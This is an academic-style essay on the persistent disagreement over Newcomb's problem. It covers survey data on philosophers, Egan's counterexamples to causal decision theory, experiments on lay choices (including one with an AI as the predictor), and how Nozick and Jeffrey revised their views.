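A player still has to choose, and learning that there is no fact about which choice is rational doesn't tell her which boxes to take. Critics make the same complaint about pluralist theories in general. *Pluralism and Practical Reason* (2004), a University of Tennessee dissertation, describes the charge that such theories are indecisive because they can't guarantee a single answer about what to do, and replies that the demand for a single right answer is too strict.

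People often choose when there is no fact about which option is rational. Someone with two job offers may find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good either, since a small raise in one wouldn't make it the better offer. She can still accept one without believing that taking the other would have been a mistake. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2014) says that such gaps occur throughout ordinary life and that decision theory should allow for them.

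It is less clear what rule a person facing a case like Newcomb's problem should follow. Bales (2018), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, considers a rule he calls liberal, which lets her choose any option that is permissible on at least one sharpening. Nobody could criticize her choice from a neutral standpoint, because any critic would have to set aside the sharpening that permits it. But he thinks a single counterexample defeats both this rule and a rival he calls conservative.

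Adding a third option to Newcomb's problem shows how a rule like the liberal one can go wrong. Suppose the player may also take the opaque box and $900 of the visible $1,000, and that a predictor who forecasts this choice puts $990,000 in the opaque box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the new option is worth $981,000 according to EDT, compared with $990,000 for one-boxing. According to CDT, it is worth $100 less than two-boxing. The liberal rule forbids it because it is not the best option on either theory, even though it is close to the best on both. Yet the rule allows two-boxing, which is worth only $11,000 according to EDT.

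Choices made one after another cause a different problem. Suppose one-boxing requires a $500 permit, which the player can buy after the predictor has filled the boxes. She buys it because EDT favors one-boxing, then decides to follow CDT and takes both boxes. EDT permits the first step and CDT permits the second, but neither theory recommends paying $500 for a permit and not using it. So even if there is no fact about which choice is rational, the player has to be consistent across her choices.

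Few players will be certain that there is no fact about which choice is rational. Horton and Ross argue in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference* that the dominant accounts of choice under uncertainty about values can't be applied to people who give some credence to indeterminate theories. They propose that an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility relative to permissible preferences. On this proposal, a player who may care about either the effects of a choice or the evidence it provides could permissibly take one box or two.

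A simpler approach is to ignore the possibility that there is no fact, since it favors neither act, and decide using the remaining possibilities. If the player is 90% sure that there is no fact and gives EDT and CDT 5% each, EDT implies that two-boxing would cost her $979,000, and CDT implies that one-boxing would cost her $1,000. Weighted by her confidence in each theory, the losses are $48,950 and $50, so she should take one box. This calculation assumes that a dollar lost matters equally under both theories, which someone who thinks the standards can't be ranked has no reason to accept.

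## The view that philosophy is slow and fifty years is not long

The disagreement may need no special explanation. Philosophers have argued about free will for more than two thousand years without agreeing, and Nozick published Newcomb's problem only in 1969. On this view, the problem can have a correct answer, which one of the two camps may already hold, but philosophers take a very long time to agree on such questions.

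Many philosophers worry about how slowly philosophy progresses. According to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), they often treat the lack of consensus on core questions as proof that philosophy doesn't advance, and some now reply that these questions have no true answers, or that finding the answers is not a primary goal. In the 2020 survey, 42% of philosophers thought philosophy had made a lot of progress, 47% a little, and 4% none.

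### Agreement in philosophy and in the sciences

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, takes it as obvious that philosophy makes some progress and asks why it doesn't make more. He measures a field's progress over a period by collective convergence to the truth, which is how much more its experts agree by the end on the correct answers to the questions that experts considered biggest at the start. He counts convergence as large if it matches what mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists achieved over the same period.

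Nobody can check philosophers' answers against the truth, so he argues from how much they agree. Philosophers have converged less than scientists on answers to their big questions, right or wrong. Unless scientists have mostly converged on falsehoods, philosophers have probably converged less on the right answers too.

As evidence, Chalmers compares progress on two lists of problems. David Hilbert set mathematicians 23 problems in 1900, and by Chalmers's count in 2014 they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven more. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems and have come close on almost none.

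Chalmers also uses the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which Newcomb's problem was one of 30 questions. Only one answer, realism about the external world, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the questions the leading answer had less than 60%.

The split over Newcomb's problem isn't unusual among those questions. Twenty-one of them offered a choice of two answers. Philosophers who chose one of the two split 60 to 40 on Newcomb's problem. They split more evenly on six of the other twenty, including whether abstract objects such as numbers exist and whether a person would survive teletransportation, and less evenly on fourteen.

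But a problem doesn't stay unresolved just because it is young. In 1967, Philippa Foot published the trolley problem, about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In 2009, 68% of philosophers would have diverted the trolley and 8% would not. They may have agreed from the start, since most people outside philosophy give the same answer, so the case shows only that experts needn't be divided over a problem as old as Newcomb's.

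### How far opinion moved in eleven years

One of the PhilPapers comparisons between the 2009 and 2020 surveys follows philosophers from the 2009 target group who answered both. It measures change by the "swing" toward an answer, which is the change in that answer's relative strength between the surveys. An answer's relative strength is the share of respondents who chose it minus the average share for all the answers to that question. Subtracting the average removes the effect of people becoming more or less willing to pick an answer at all.

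Among people surveyed both times, the two camps on Newcomb's problem shrank by almost the same amount, so the published swing is zero. Most swings in this group were under 2 points. The largest were 5.9 points toward not switching the trolley and 5.4 points away from the view that the standards for knowledge claims never vary with context. Newcomb's problem isn't among the ten largest swings for comparable departments either.

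These figures count against the idea that philosophers are slowly converging. Slow convergence should produce a small drift toward one answer. In comparable departments, two-boxers led by 10.1 points in 2009 and 11.1 points in 2020. The extra point could easily be sampling error. Even if it is real, at that pace the lead would take about three centuries to reach 40 points. Among decision theorists in those departments who took a side, the share of one-boxers fell from 30% to about 24%, but each group had fewer than 30 people, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

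The Sleeping Beauty problem is a younger puzzle that can be compared with Newcomb's. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget any earlier waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers answer one-half, because the coin is fair and she has learned nothing she didn't expect to learn. Others answer one-third, because over many repetitions about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

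Philosophers have discussed this problem widely only since Elga published a paper on it in 2000. Yet of the 13 decision theorists in comparable departments who answered the 2020 question, seven (54%) chose one-third, one (8%) chose one-half, two preferred some other answer, and three were undecided. Philosophers as a whole were much less decided, with 27% choosing one-third, 20% one-half, and 42% undecided. So specialists leaned at least as heavily toward one answer after twenty years as they did on Newcomb's problem after fifty, though eight people are too few to support a stronger claim. The two puzzles are also alike in that everyone agrees on certain facts (how often each kind of waking would occur, or who gets rich) but disagrees about what follows from them.

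### Results since 1969

Chalmers finds plenty of agreement on smaller questions, especially on claims that rule something out. His best-known example is that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. But almost a quarter of the philosophers who answered a question about it in 2020 accepted that definition.

Another of his examples is Lewis's proof that the probability of a conditional is not always the corresponding conditional probability. This bears directly on Newcomb's problem because EDT uses conditional probabilities and Gibbard and Harper's causal formula uses probabilities of conditionals. If the two were always equal, the theories could never disagree.

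Decision theorists have also shown that the verdict doesn't depend on how one draws the table. With columns for "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken", neither act dominates, and this once looked like a point for one-boxers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the causal formula to that table. Let q be the player's probability that the predictor forecast two-boxing. If she took both boxes, the predictor would be correct only if it had forecast two-boxing, so the values are:

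- One box: (1 − q) × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000 = (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000, as with the usual table. EDT also gives the same values with either table, so the two theories disagree whichever table is used.

The formal foundations also favor neither theory. A representation theorem is a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Jeffrey had a theorem of this kind for EDT, and Brad Armendt proved one for CDT in 1986. In 1999 Joyce proved a single theorem that yields either theory, depending on how one interprets its probabilities.

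Some recent theorems favor CDT. Bacon showed in 2022 that only followers of CDT maximize the expectation of actual value, which he thinks should guide action. Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information. An older objection to EDT is that its followers would pay to wear a blindfold when the boxes are transparent. A one-boxer can accept both proofs but deny that the expectation of actual value should guide her, or that more information always helps.

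Jeffrey introduced the idea of a ratifiable decision, one that still looks best after a person has made it and considered what making it tells her. Suppose the player decides to take one box. With a 99% predictor, she is now 99% sure that the opaque box holds the million, but taking both boxes looks $1,000 better, so her decision is not ratifiable. If she decides to take both, she is 99% sure that the opaque box is empty, and taking both still looks $1,000 better, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice.

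Some problems have no ratifiable choice. Gibbard and Harper adapted an example from an old tale. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him at midnight, and he escapes if Death looks in the wrong city. He can stay or go to Aleppo, but Death is good at predicting where people will be. If he decides to stay, he has reason to think Death will come to Damascus, and if he decides to leave, he has reason to think Death will be in Aleppo. Either way, he then has reason to wish he had decided otherwise. Tossing a coin is ratifiable, provided Death can't predict the toss.

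### Egan's counterexamples to causal decision theory

CDT came under serious threat when the philosopher Andy Egan turned to cases where making a choice is evidence that the choice is a bad one. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005, published in a journal in 2007), Egan says that cases like the smoking gene converted him to CDT, then argues that CDT has fatal counterexamples of its own.

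In the case he calls the Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, not shooting is worth 0, and missing is worth −10 because he always finds out about failed attempts. She has practiced and has a good gun, so she thinks she would probably hit him if she shot. But she also knows of a brain lesion that makes people attempt murder and ruins their aim at the critical moment, and most people who shoot have it.

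Egan requires only that Mary thinks a hit more likely than a miss before she decides, and a miss more likely supposing she shoots. Both conditions hold if, for example, she would hit with probability 0.9 without the lesion and 0.1 with it, and she gives herself a 20% chance of having the lesion, but an 80% chance supposing she shoots.

- CDT uses the 20%. Her chance of hitting is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so shooting is worth 0.74 × 10 − 0.26 × 10 = 4.8, and she should shoot.
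- EDT uses the 80%. Her chance of hitting is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so shooting is worth −4.8, and she should not.

Egan thinks it is plainly irrational for Mary to shoot. He admits that some people don't share this intuition, but finds that nearly everyone thinks it is irrational to press the button in his other main case, the Psychopath Button. Pressing it would kill all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. If Paul starts out thinking it very unlikely that he is a psychopath, then according to CDT he should press.

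Egan argued that CDT goes wrong in these cases for the same reason that it gets the smoking case right. It evaluates a person's acts using the beliefs she had about their effects before she considered doing any of them, so it leaves out what an act would reveal about its own results. He had no replacement for CDT and wrote that he wished he did.

One of several replies appeals to a version of CDT that requires ratifiable choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this version doesn't tell Mary to shoot, since deciding to shoot would convince her that she will miss. But it doesn't tell her to refrain either, since deciding not to shoot would make her surer that she lacks the lesion, and shooting would then look even better. What to do when no choice is ratifiable remains an open problem.

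Gallow and David Barnett proposed degrees of ratifiability, meaning how much better an act looks than its rival, supposing the person does it. Two-boxing scores $1,000 and one-boxing −$1,000, so the rule favors two-boxing. Under the rule, Paul should also leave the button alone, because pressing would make him expect to die, while refraining would leave him with only a mild regret. But with the numbers above, Mary should still shoot. Shooting scores −4.8, and refraining scores lower because, supposing she refrains, shooting looks worth more than 4.8. Borchert and Spencer argued in 2024 that solutions to unstable problems like these are hard to reconcile with two-boxing.

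Ahmed is a critic of CDT, but in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) he argues that Egan's cases don't refute it unless Newcomb's problem already does. *Egan and Agents* treats Egan's argument as a dilemma with counterexamples to both CDT and EDT, and proposes a repaired EDT. Where a test shows that EDT would mislead the player, she replaces her conditional probabilities with equal ones, which put two-boxing $1,000 ahead. Levinstein and Soares apply FDT to both of Egan's cases and conclude that it gives the right verdict on the Murder Lesion once the case is spelled out correctly. Elga has since raised another dilemma for CDT, about choice in a deterministic world, with a formal proof, and Fusco (2023) has defended CDT against it by treating the laws of nature as predictors.

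CDT's defenders have had to do a great deal of work to answer Egan's paper, but thirteen years after it appeared, 73% of the decision theorists surveyed still favored two boxes. Some of them may have given up CDT but kept two-boxing, as Spencer and Wells did.

### Whether slowness explains anything

Chalmers calls this pattern "sophisticated disagreement". Scientists and mathematicians start from observations and axioms that nobody in the field can reject without giving up a great deal. Philosophers can nearly always reject a premise of an argument they dislike without giving up too much, and then develop a more careful version of their view. A causal decision theorist can respond to Egan's cases by adding a ratifiability rule, accepting that Paul should press, or saying that Paul should have doubted himself sooner. An evidential decision theorist can answer the smoking gene with the tickle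 defence. Philosophers are also reluctant to accept a conclusion on the word of other experts, as *Are Philosophers Absurd?* observes, so a three-to-one majority puts little pressure on the minority.

But he thinks this comes close to just describing the problem, and he considers seven deeper explanations. Three are general forms of explanations also offered for Newcomb's problem: that there is no objective truth to find, that the parties mean different things by their words, and that training and professional attachment keep views alive. He replies that anti-realism is plausible only in some areas, and that a real dispute often remains after people clarify their words. He also doubts that sociology alone explains why the human genome project produced agreement and the mind–body problem has not.

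A fourth explanation is that fields leave philosophy once they acquire methods that settle their questions, as physics and psychology did, and the unsettled questions stay behind. That explains why philosophers have so many open questions, but not why any particular one remains unanswered. A fifth is that philosophical claims may lie too far from any data, but so do many claims in mathematics and theoretical physics, and in Newcomb's problem the data aren't in dispute. The last two explanations are that some flaw in human minds gets in the way, and that evolution never selected for philosophical ability, though it presumably didn't select for abstract mathematics either.

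Chalmers thinks all seven explanations may be partly right but are incomplete even together, because they don't explain what makes philosophical questions special or why human minds or institutions are poorly suited to them. He leaves open whether people can answer the big questions at all, and recommends working on the assumption that they can.

The slowness view is right that fifty years of disagreement is weak evidence of anything unusual. But the poor record of agreement that Chalmers describes is for big questions, such as how mind relates to body. He finds much more agreement on small ones, and whether to take one box or two is about as small and exact as a philosophical question gets. A defender of the slowness view can answer that this question depends on a big one, what makes an act worth choosing, and can't be settled first. In that case, the disagreement is explained by whatever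 keeps the big question open, which could be an ambiguous "should", a conflict over control, or the absence of any fact. Slowness would explain part of the disagreement if arguments were gradually moving philosophers toward one answer, but any movement between 2009 and 2020 was too small for the surveys to detect.

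## Experiments on what changes people's answers

Researchers can test some explanations for the disagreement by changing part of the story and seeing whether people's answers change. If people disagree because they read the story differently, clearer wording should shrink the disagreement. If they disagree because some of them think their choice affects what is in the boxes, ruling that out should move people toward taking both boxes. If they disagree about what it is rational to do, the split should remain after both changes. Only a few controlled studies exist, and nearly all their participants had no training in philosophy.

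### Early experiments and quasi-magical thinking

MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants took one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews this study and points out that participants may have thought their choice affected the forecast. Anyone who thought so was right to take one box under both CDT and EDT.

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave a version of Newcomb's problem to 40 participants who had already answered dozens of questions, many of them Prisoner's Dilemmas. They told participants that a program developed at MIT had analyzed their answers and predicted their next choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. They also said that 92% of earlier participants who took only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with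 17% of those who took both. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) took only Box B. The sample is small, and if people were evenly divided, chance would produce a majority at least this large, in either direction, about one time in twelve.

With these figures, Box B alone is worth 230 points under EDT and both boxes are worth 62.5. CDT recommends taking both unless the participant is more than 8% confident that some hidden influence is at work. With the usual prizes, 0.1% confidence is enough, so a faint suspicion explains less of the one-boxing here than it would in the standard version.

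Shafir and Tversky explained the result as quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence something already settled, although they would deny believing it. The idea came from the Prisoner's Dilemma questions. Some participants cooperated when they didn't know what the other player had done, but would have defected if they had known, whichever choice the other player had made. Similarly, many one-boxers would presumably take both boxes if they could see inside the opaque one, whether it was full or empty. On this account, uncertainty keeps people from thinking through each case separately.

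Shafir and Tversky's explanation assumes that two-boxing is correct. They thought there was no reason to take one box unless the choice affects the contents. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) disagree, and they can take one box without any magical thinking, so we can't tell from the 65% figure how many participants were thinking magically.

Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the experiment also differed from the philosophers' problem in several ways. Neal is a statistician who thinks people should take both boxes whenever the predictor works by realistic means. The program didn't exist. The points were worth about a dollar, so participants had little reason to question its record or to think for long. Ahmed has suggested that they may have believed the program detected their initial inclinations, in which case the tickle defence would apply and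 EDT would also recommend both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think so.

A real program might have worked, though. Shafir and Tversky found afterward that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on others. But with these prizes, EDT and CDT conflict once a predictor is more than 54% accurate, so building a real version of the problem may be more feasible than its critics suppose.

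### Two experiments with opposite majorities

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* predicted that most people would take one box. Its experiment moved Joyce's story of the $1,000 bill and the secret bank deposit to a game show, and replaced the psychologist with a machine that has made two million predictions without a mistake. Refusing the $1,000 is one-boxing, and taking it is two-boxing.

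They ran the experiment twice, with a few changes the second time, and the majority reversed.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| How the machine predicts | Not explained | It collects information about the player before the show |
| Questions checking that people understood the payoffs | Two, both about correct predictions | Four, including wrong predictions |
| Recruitment site | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
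| People recruited | 343 | 320 |
| People kept in the analysis | 99 | 92 |
| One-boxers | 84 (84.8%) | 31 (33.7%) |

Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 51 points between groups of this size. But the researchers changed three things at once, so the results don't show which one mattered. The sentence about collecting information may have persuaded people that the machine did not see the future. The extra questions may have made people notice that the machine could be wrong, and that the money was either already there or not. Or the two sites may have attracted different people.

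The researchers think the questions mattered most. Shafir and Tversky had also told participants how the predictor worked, and most of them still took one box. The two questions in the first experiment covered only cases where the machine was right, in which refusing pays $1 million and taking pays $1,000. People who had just worked out those two payoffs may have been primed to refuse. This is a reasonable guess, but it relies on comparing studies with different prizes, predictors and participants. Randomly assigning people from one site to versions that differ in a single feature would be a much better test.

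The list of questions printed for the second experiment repeats the one about a player who takes the $1,000 after the machine predicted a refusal, and omits the one about a player who takes it after a correct prediction. This may be an error in the write-up. If participants really saw that list, they worked out the two-boxer's best result twice without ever working out her usual one, which could have pushed them toward taking the $1,000.

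The researchers also excluded 472 of the 663 people they recruited (71%) for failing attention checks or getting a comprehension question wrong. Some of the comprehension questions were about an unrelated story. Excluding people who misunderstood makes sense when the aim is to learn what people think of the problem. But the remaining 29% may be unusually careful readers, and the two experiments' questions selected for somewhat different people, so neither experiment's percentage is a good estimate of what the public would choose.

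The researchers conclude that many people use a tacit rule that two things with a very strong correlation must be causally connected. This resembles quasi-magical thinking, since people can follow the rule without believing that the choice affects the past. On this account, the extra questions made people rely on the rule less. If that is right, the results support a modest form of the view that people disagree about causation, in which many lay one-boxers reason as though the choice has an effect and would agree with CDT if they stopped. The results also support the view that the problem is badly posed, because small changes in how it was presented went with such different answers. But about a third of the second group still took one box, and the experiment doesn't show whether they followed the tacit rule, as the researchers suspect, or had evidential reasons.

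### What two-boxers want to learn

Both experiments also tested the distinction behind Joyce's example of Rachel, who takes the $1,000 but wishes she were the type to refuse it. Joyce separates how good an act is as news from how good it is as a choice, and says people often feel torn about the problem because these two judgments conflict.

To find out whether ordinary two-boxers think this way, the researchers asked participants to imagine waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had decided, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. If two-boxers drew Joyce's distinction, most should have hoped to learn that they had refused the $1,000. Instead, 9 of the 15 two-boxers in the first experiment and 56 of the 61 in the second preferred to learn that they had taken it.

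This preference is strange for anyone who believes the machine's record, since that news means the million is almost certainly missing. Some participants may have doubted that the machine could predict them. Others may have wanted their second answer to match their first, or read the question as asking whether they still approved of their choice. Whatever the reason, the result suggests that most of these two-boxers didn't reach their answer through Joyce's reasoning. They agree with causal decision theorists about taking both boxes, but perhaps for a simpler reason, such as not wanting to turn down $1,000. That doesn't count against Joyce's argument, but it means a popular majority for two boxes supports CDT less than it seems to.

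The researchers also tested whether two-boxers care less about the past in general, since they argue that the forecast has already been made. Many people are future-biased, meaning that they would rather have a pain behind them and a pleasure ahead of them. Two-boxers didn't show more of this bias. In the second experiment, 38% of two-boxers and 42% of one-boxers were future-biased, and there was no link in the first experiment either. So lay two-boxing doesn't seem to come from a general indifference to the past.

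### An AI as the predictor

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four larger studies with 1,305 people recruited online. In the main task, Box A held $1 and Box B held $3 or nothing, and participants kept what they won. Some were told that an AI had predicted their choice and filled Box B accordingly, and others that a random device had decided. Nobody was told how accurate the AI was, and it made no predictions. In the first study, the computer always put the $3 in Box B.

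| Study | Random device | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First (200 people) | 26.0% took one box | 41.0% |
| Second, without a chat or practice draws beforehand | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Second, with a chat or practice draws beforehand | 15.3% | 42.0% |

Earlier experiments had no comparison with a random device. With a random device, taking one box gives up $1 for nothing, so the 15% to 26% who did so give a rough measure of how often people choose one box through confusion, guesswork or some motive unrelated to prediction. Anyone who treats the answers in the other experiments as considered judgments has to allow for a similar amount of noise.

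The sure prize is a third of the large one, so CDT favors one box only for someone more than 33% confident that her choice settles what is in Box B. A slight suspicion that it does can't account for the extra one-boxers. EDT doesn't easily account for them either, because it favors one box only for someone who thinks the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. After choosing, participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, so belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't explain their different choices.

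Naito and Shirado propose that one-boxers expect their actual choice to match the one they anticipate making, and so treat choice and prediction as linked. They estimated this expectation for each group from the choices it was supposed to explain, rather than measuring it separately, so the proposal's fit to the data is not an independent test of it.

Participants' explanations vary more than any of the theories would suggest. One reasoned much as a follower of EDT would, and decided that with an accurate AI the only way to win the most was to commit to Box B. Another expected the AI to predict a cautious choice and tried to do the opposite. That plan fails because if the AI had predicted a cautious choice of both boxes, Box B would be empty.

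Beliefs about free will and determinism showed no link with choice in the first two studies, which fits the weak correlations among philosophers. People who knew more about AI and people who liked taking risks were more likely to take one box.

In a third study, participants read everyday stories in which a prediction had already fixed a decision. In one, a company had decided whether to offer them a job after predicting whether they would interview elsewhere. People gave up the extra benefit in 27% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction. These results don't support Neal's hope that everyone will see that two-boxing is right once the scenario is concrete and realistic. However, the stories gave no accuracy figures, and some participants clearly ignored the statement that the decision was final. One wrote that the AI "will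 screen me out" for applying to two tasks, as if it had yet to decide.

The fourth study repeated the box task for five rounds and showed people the result each time. When the AI always predicted two-boxing, one-boxing fell steadily to 31% in the last round. When it always predicted one-boxing, the one-boxing rate stayed about the same, even though two-boxers earned $4 a round and one-boxers $3. Feedback changed some people's answers, but these predictors were not reliable, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a reliable one.

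### Whether each person is divided

All these studies count people by their final answer. The philosopher Joshua Knobe doubts that such counts reveal what people find intuitive. In *Conflicting Intuitions* (2026), he argues that when a long-standing philosophical question splits a group, most of its members feel drawn to both answers. Each then has to choose one, and the process of choosing may be separate from the processes that produce the intuitions.

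Knobe's best evidence comes from studies that let people express both intuitions. In one, participants responded separately to statements that free will is compatible with determinism and statements that it isn't, and most agreed with both. Another used the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle in which a ship's planks are replaced one by one and the old planks are then reassembled into a second ship. People divide when they have to choose which ship is the original, but when a researcher added the option that it makes sense to say either, most chose it. Knobe calls the evidence for the hypothesis moderate and expects some exceptions.

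He doesn't discuss Newcomb's problem, but it is the kind of long-standing debate he has in mind. Joyce's remark that people feel torn fits his account, and so does the size of the shift between the two game-show experiments. If most people have both intuitions, a small change in presentation could move many of them from one answer to the other. Having both intuitions would also fit the view that "rational" has two senses, or that it has two standards with neither ranked above the other, since a person could respond to both.

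By contrast, the people Nozick asked did not seem torn. Neal quotes Robert Stalnaker, who remembers thinking at first that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by always predicting two-boxing. Someone drawn to both answers should be less surprised that others choose differently. The two-boxers who also hoped to learn that they had two-boxed showed little sign of conflict either.

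Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen have since tested the hypothesis on fifteen thought experiments, using people's own reports and their mouse movements as they chose. *Philosophical Thought Experiments Elicit Conflicting Intuitions* (Bauer 2026) reports their main result, that the more popular an answer is, the more the people who reject it still feel drawn to it. If Newcomb's problem follows this pattern, both camps should feel a substantial pull from the other side, because neither answer is rare. Researchers could check by asking people to rate each argument separately instead of choosing between them. None of the Newcomb experiments described here did so.

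### What lay answers can show about specialists

Changes in wording that alter the answers of people who spend a few minutes on the problem should affect decision theorists much less, because they have worked through all four payoffs many times and most already accept that the choice doesn't affect the forecast. The experiments can help explain why newspaper readers split, and perhaps why specialists favor two boxes more than readers do. In the second game-show experiment, 66% took the $1,000, not far from the 60% of philosophy faculty who chose two boxes in 2009, among those who took a side. Training may, in part, make people consider the cases where the predictor is wrong, as the four questions did.

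Lay answers matter more directly when philosophers use them as premises. One argument for EDT holds that most people take one box, that this reveals an evidential intuition, and that a theory of rational choice should respect widely shared intuitions. The second game-show experiment casts doubt on whether most people take one box. Ninan disputes that taking one box reveals an evidential intuition, and thinks one-boxers may instead be responding to a slight suspicion that their choice influences what is in the boxes. If Knobe is right, the percentage choosing each answer matters little, because a specialist who rejects the majority's answer may share all the majority's intuitions and have thought about them for longer.

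The minority of specialists who favor taking one box are the hardest group to explain with this evidence. Ahmed accepts that the choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes, knows every payoff, and still recommends taking one box. No experiment so far has identified lay one-boxers who share this understanding of the problem and asked them for their reasons.

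## Decision theorists who changed their minds

Experiments with members of the public record what people choose but seldom why. A few specialists have published their reasons for giving up a view about Newcomb's problem, and those reasons are evidence of what divides the two camps. If a new case or proof changed their minds, the question probably has an answer that people can find by argument, while if they changed their minds by reinterpreting the question, it may be confused or ambiguous. Philosophers seldom change their views, so there are few examples.

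### Nozick's weighted average

Nozick favored taking both boxes in 1969, but according to Schmidtz and Wright, he found the case for taking one box compelling if the player knows that the predictor is never wrong. They think he was mistaken about this exception. Suppose the predictor has no million dollars and always leaves the opaque box empty, and somebody tells every player this. The players all take both boxes, as forecast, so the predictor is never wrong, yet taking both boxes is clearly the right choice.

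By 1993, in *The Nature of Rationality*, Nozick no longer trusted any single principle. His argument turned on the size of the sure prize. Dominance recommends two boxes even if the transparent box holds only $1, and EDT recommends one box even if it holds close to $1,000,000. Nozick thought hardly anyone would follow either principle to that extreme, and concluded that it would be unreasonable to place "absolute confidence" in one of them. He proposed ranking acts by their decision value, which combines several standards:

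DV(A) = Wc × U(A) + We × V(A) + Ws × S(A)

U(A) and V(A) are the causal and evidential values of the act, and each W is the weight given to the value it multiplies. S(A) is the act's symbolic value, the value of what it stands for. A dieter may see tonight's dessert as standing for every dessert she will be tempted to eat, and so count eating it as worse than eating a single dessert. A player who cares only about money can ignore this term.

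With a 99% accurate predictor and the usual prizes, the expected value of one-boxing is $979,000 higher than that of two-boxing under EDT, but $1,000 lower under CDT. One-boxing therefore has the higher decision value once EDT's weight exceeds about a thousandth of CDT's. If the transparent box holds $900,000, one-boxing's expected value is only $80,000 higher under EDT and is $900,000 lower under CDT, so one-boxing has the higher decision value only if EDT's weight is more than 11 times CDT's.

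In general, if w is EDT's share of the two weights, one-boxing wins whenever the sure prize is below w × $980,000.

| EDT's share of the weight | Sure prize above which the player takes both boxes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $980 |
| 10% | $98,000 |
| 50% | $490,000 |
| 100% | $980,000 |

Nozick's theory recommends one box in the standard problem to everyone except people who give evidential decision theory almost no weight. *Evolution in Action*, Reason's review of Nozick's book, describes the result as a little of the evidential theory's advice mixed with a dollop of the causal theory's.

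But people who switch answers as the sure prize grows may be unsure whether their choice affects the opaque box, rather than weighting two principles. A follower of CDT who is 10% confident that her choice determines what is in the box switches to taking both boxes when the sure prize reaches $100,000, almost exactly where a 10% weight on EDT would make her switch. Schmidtz and Wright favor an explanation of this kind. They imagine a player who is leaving with the opaque box under her arm when someone offers her another $1,000. Nobody would refuse it, and they think the only change is that she is now more confident her choice can't affect what is in the box.

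If Nozick's weights measure uncertainty about which theory is correct, he still thought that one of them was. But he also suggested that both principles are legitimate and that both should count. On that reading, he had adopted a third theory, which can recommend one box or two depending on the sums of money. He didn't say what the weights should be, so the theory doesn't settle what to do when the sure prize is $500,000.

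### Jeffrey's three positions

Richard Jeffrey, who founded EDT, wanted a theory of choice that didn't rely on the notion of a cause. According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), examples like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest evidential value is not always the one to choose. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* he added the ratifiability test, which asks whether an act still looks best once the player has decided on it. He meant it to rule out the mistaken choices while keeping his framework.

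Skyrms makes the test exact by letting K stand for the states she can't influence, and defining the value of an act B on the supposition that she has decided on A:

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(K and B)

A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. With a 99% predictor, the values are:

| Player supposes she has decided on | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
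|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

EDT compares the top left figure with the bottom right one and recommends taking one box. Ratifiability compares figures within a row, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey could therefore accept two-boxing and keep his formula.

The player can't apply the test until she has separated the states she influences from those she doesn't. Skyrms points out that this requires causal judgment, which Jeffrey had hoped to avoid.

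The test also gives poor guidance in other problems. In a case Skyrms calls the Nice Demon, a player picks act 1 or act 2. A demon that is certain to forecast her choice correctly has arranged a reward of 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2, but she gets nothing if she picks the act it didn't forecast. Both acts are ratifiable, since deciding on either makes the other look worthless, so the test doesn't favor the larger reward. Other problems, such as that of the man deciding whether to flee Death in Damascus, have no ratifiable act.

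Jeffrey's *Decision*, a later book chapter, has a note listing these earlier positions. He acknowledged that ratifiability broke down in certain cases, and that he had gone on treating Newcomb problems as decision problems when he recast the idea in 1988 and 1993. The chapter drops that assumption too. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As a person deliberates, her probabilities for her own acts change, until one of them is close to 1.
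2. In a genuine decision, the probability of each state given each act stays constant while this happens. Jeffrey thinks that is how a person shows that she regards the act as influencing the state.
3. In a Newcomb problem, some hidden condition influences both the act and the state. The probabilities given that condition stay constant, and the link between act and state changes as she learns about herself.
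4. She is therefore discovering what she is already committed to, and has no decision left to make.

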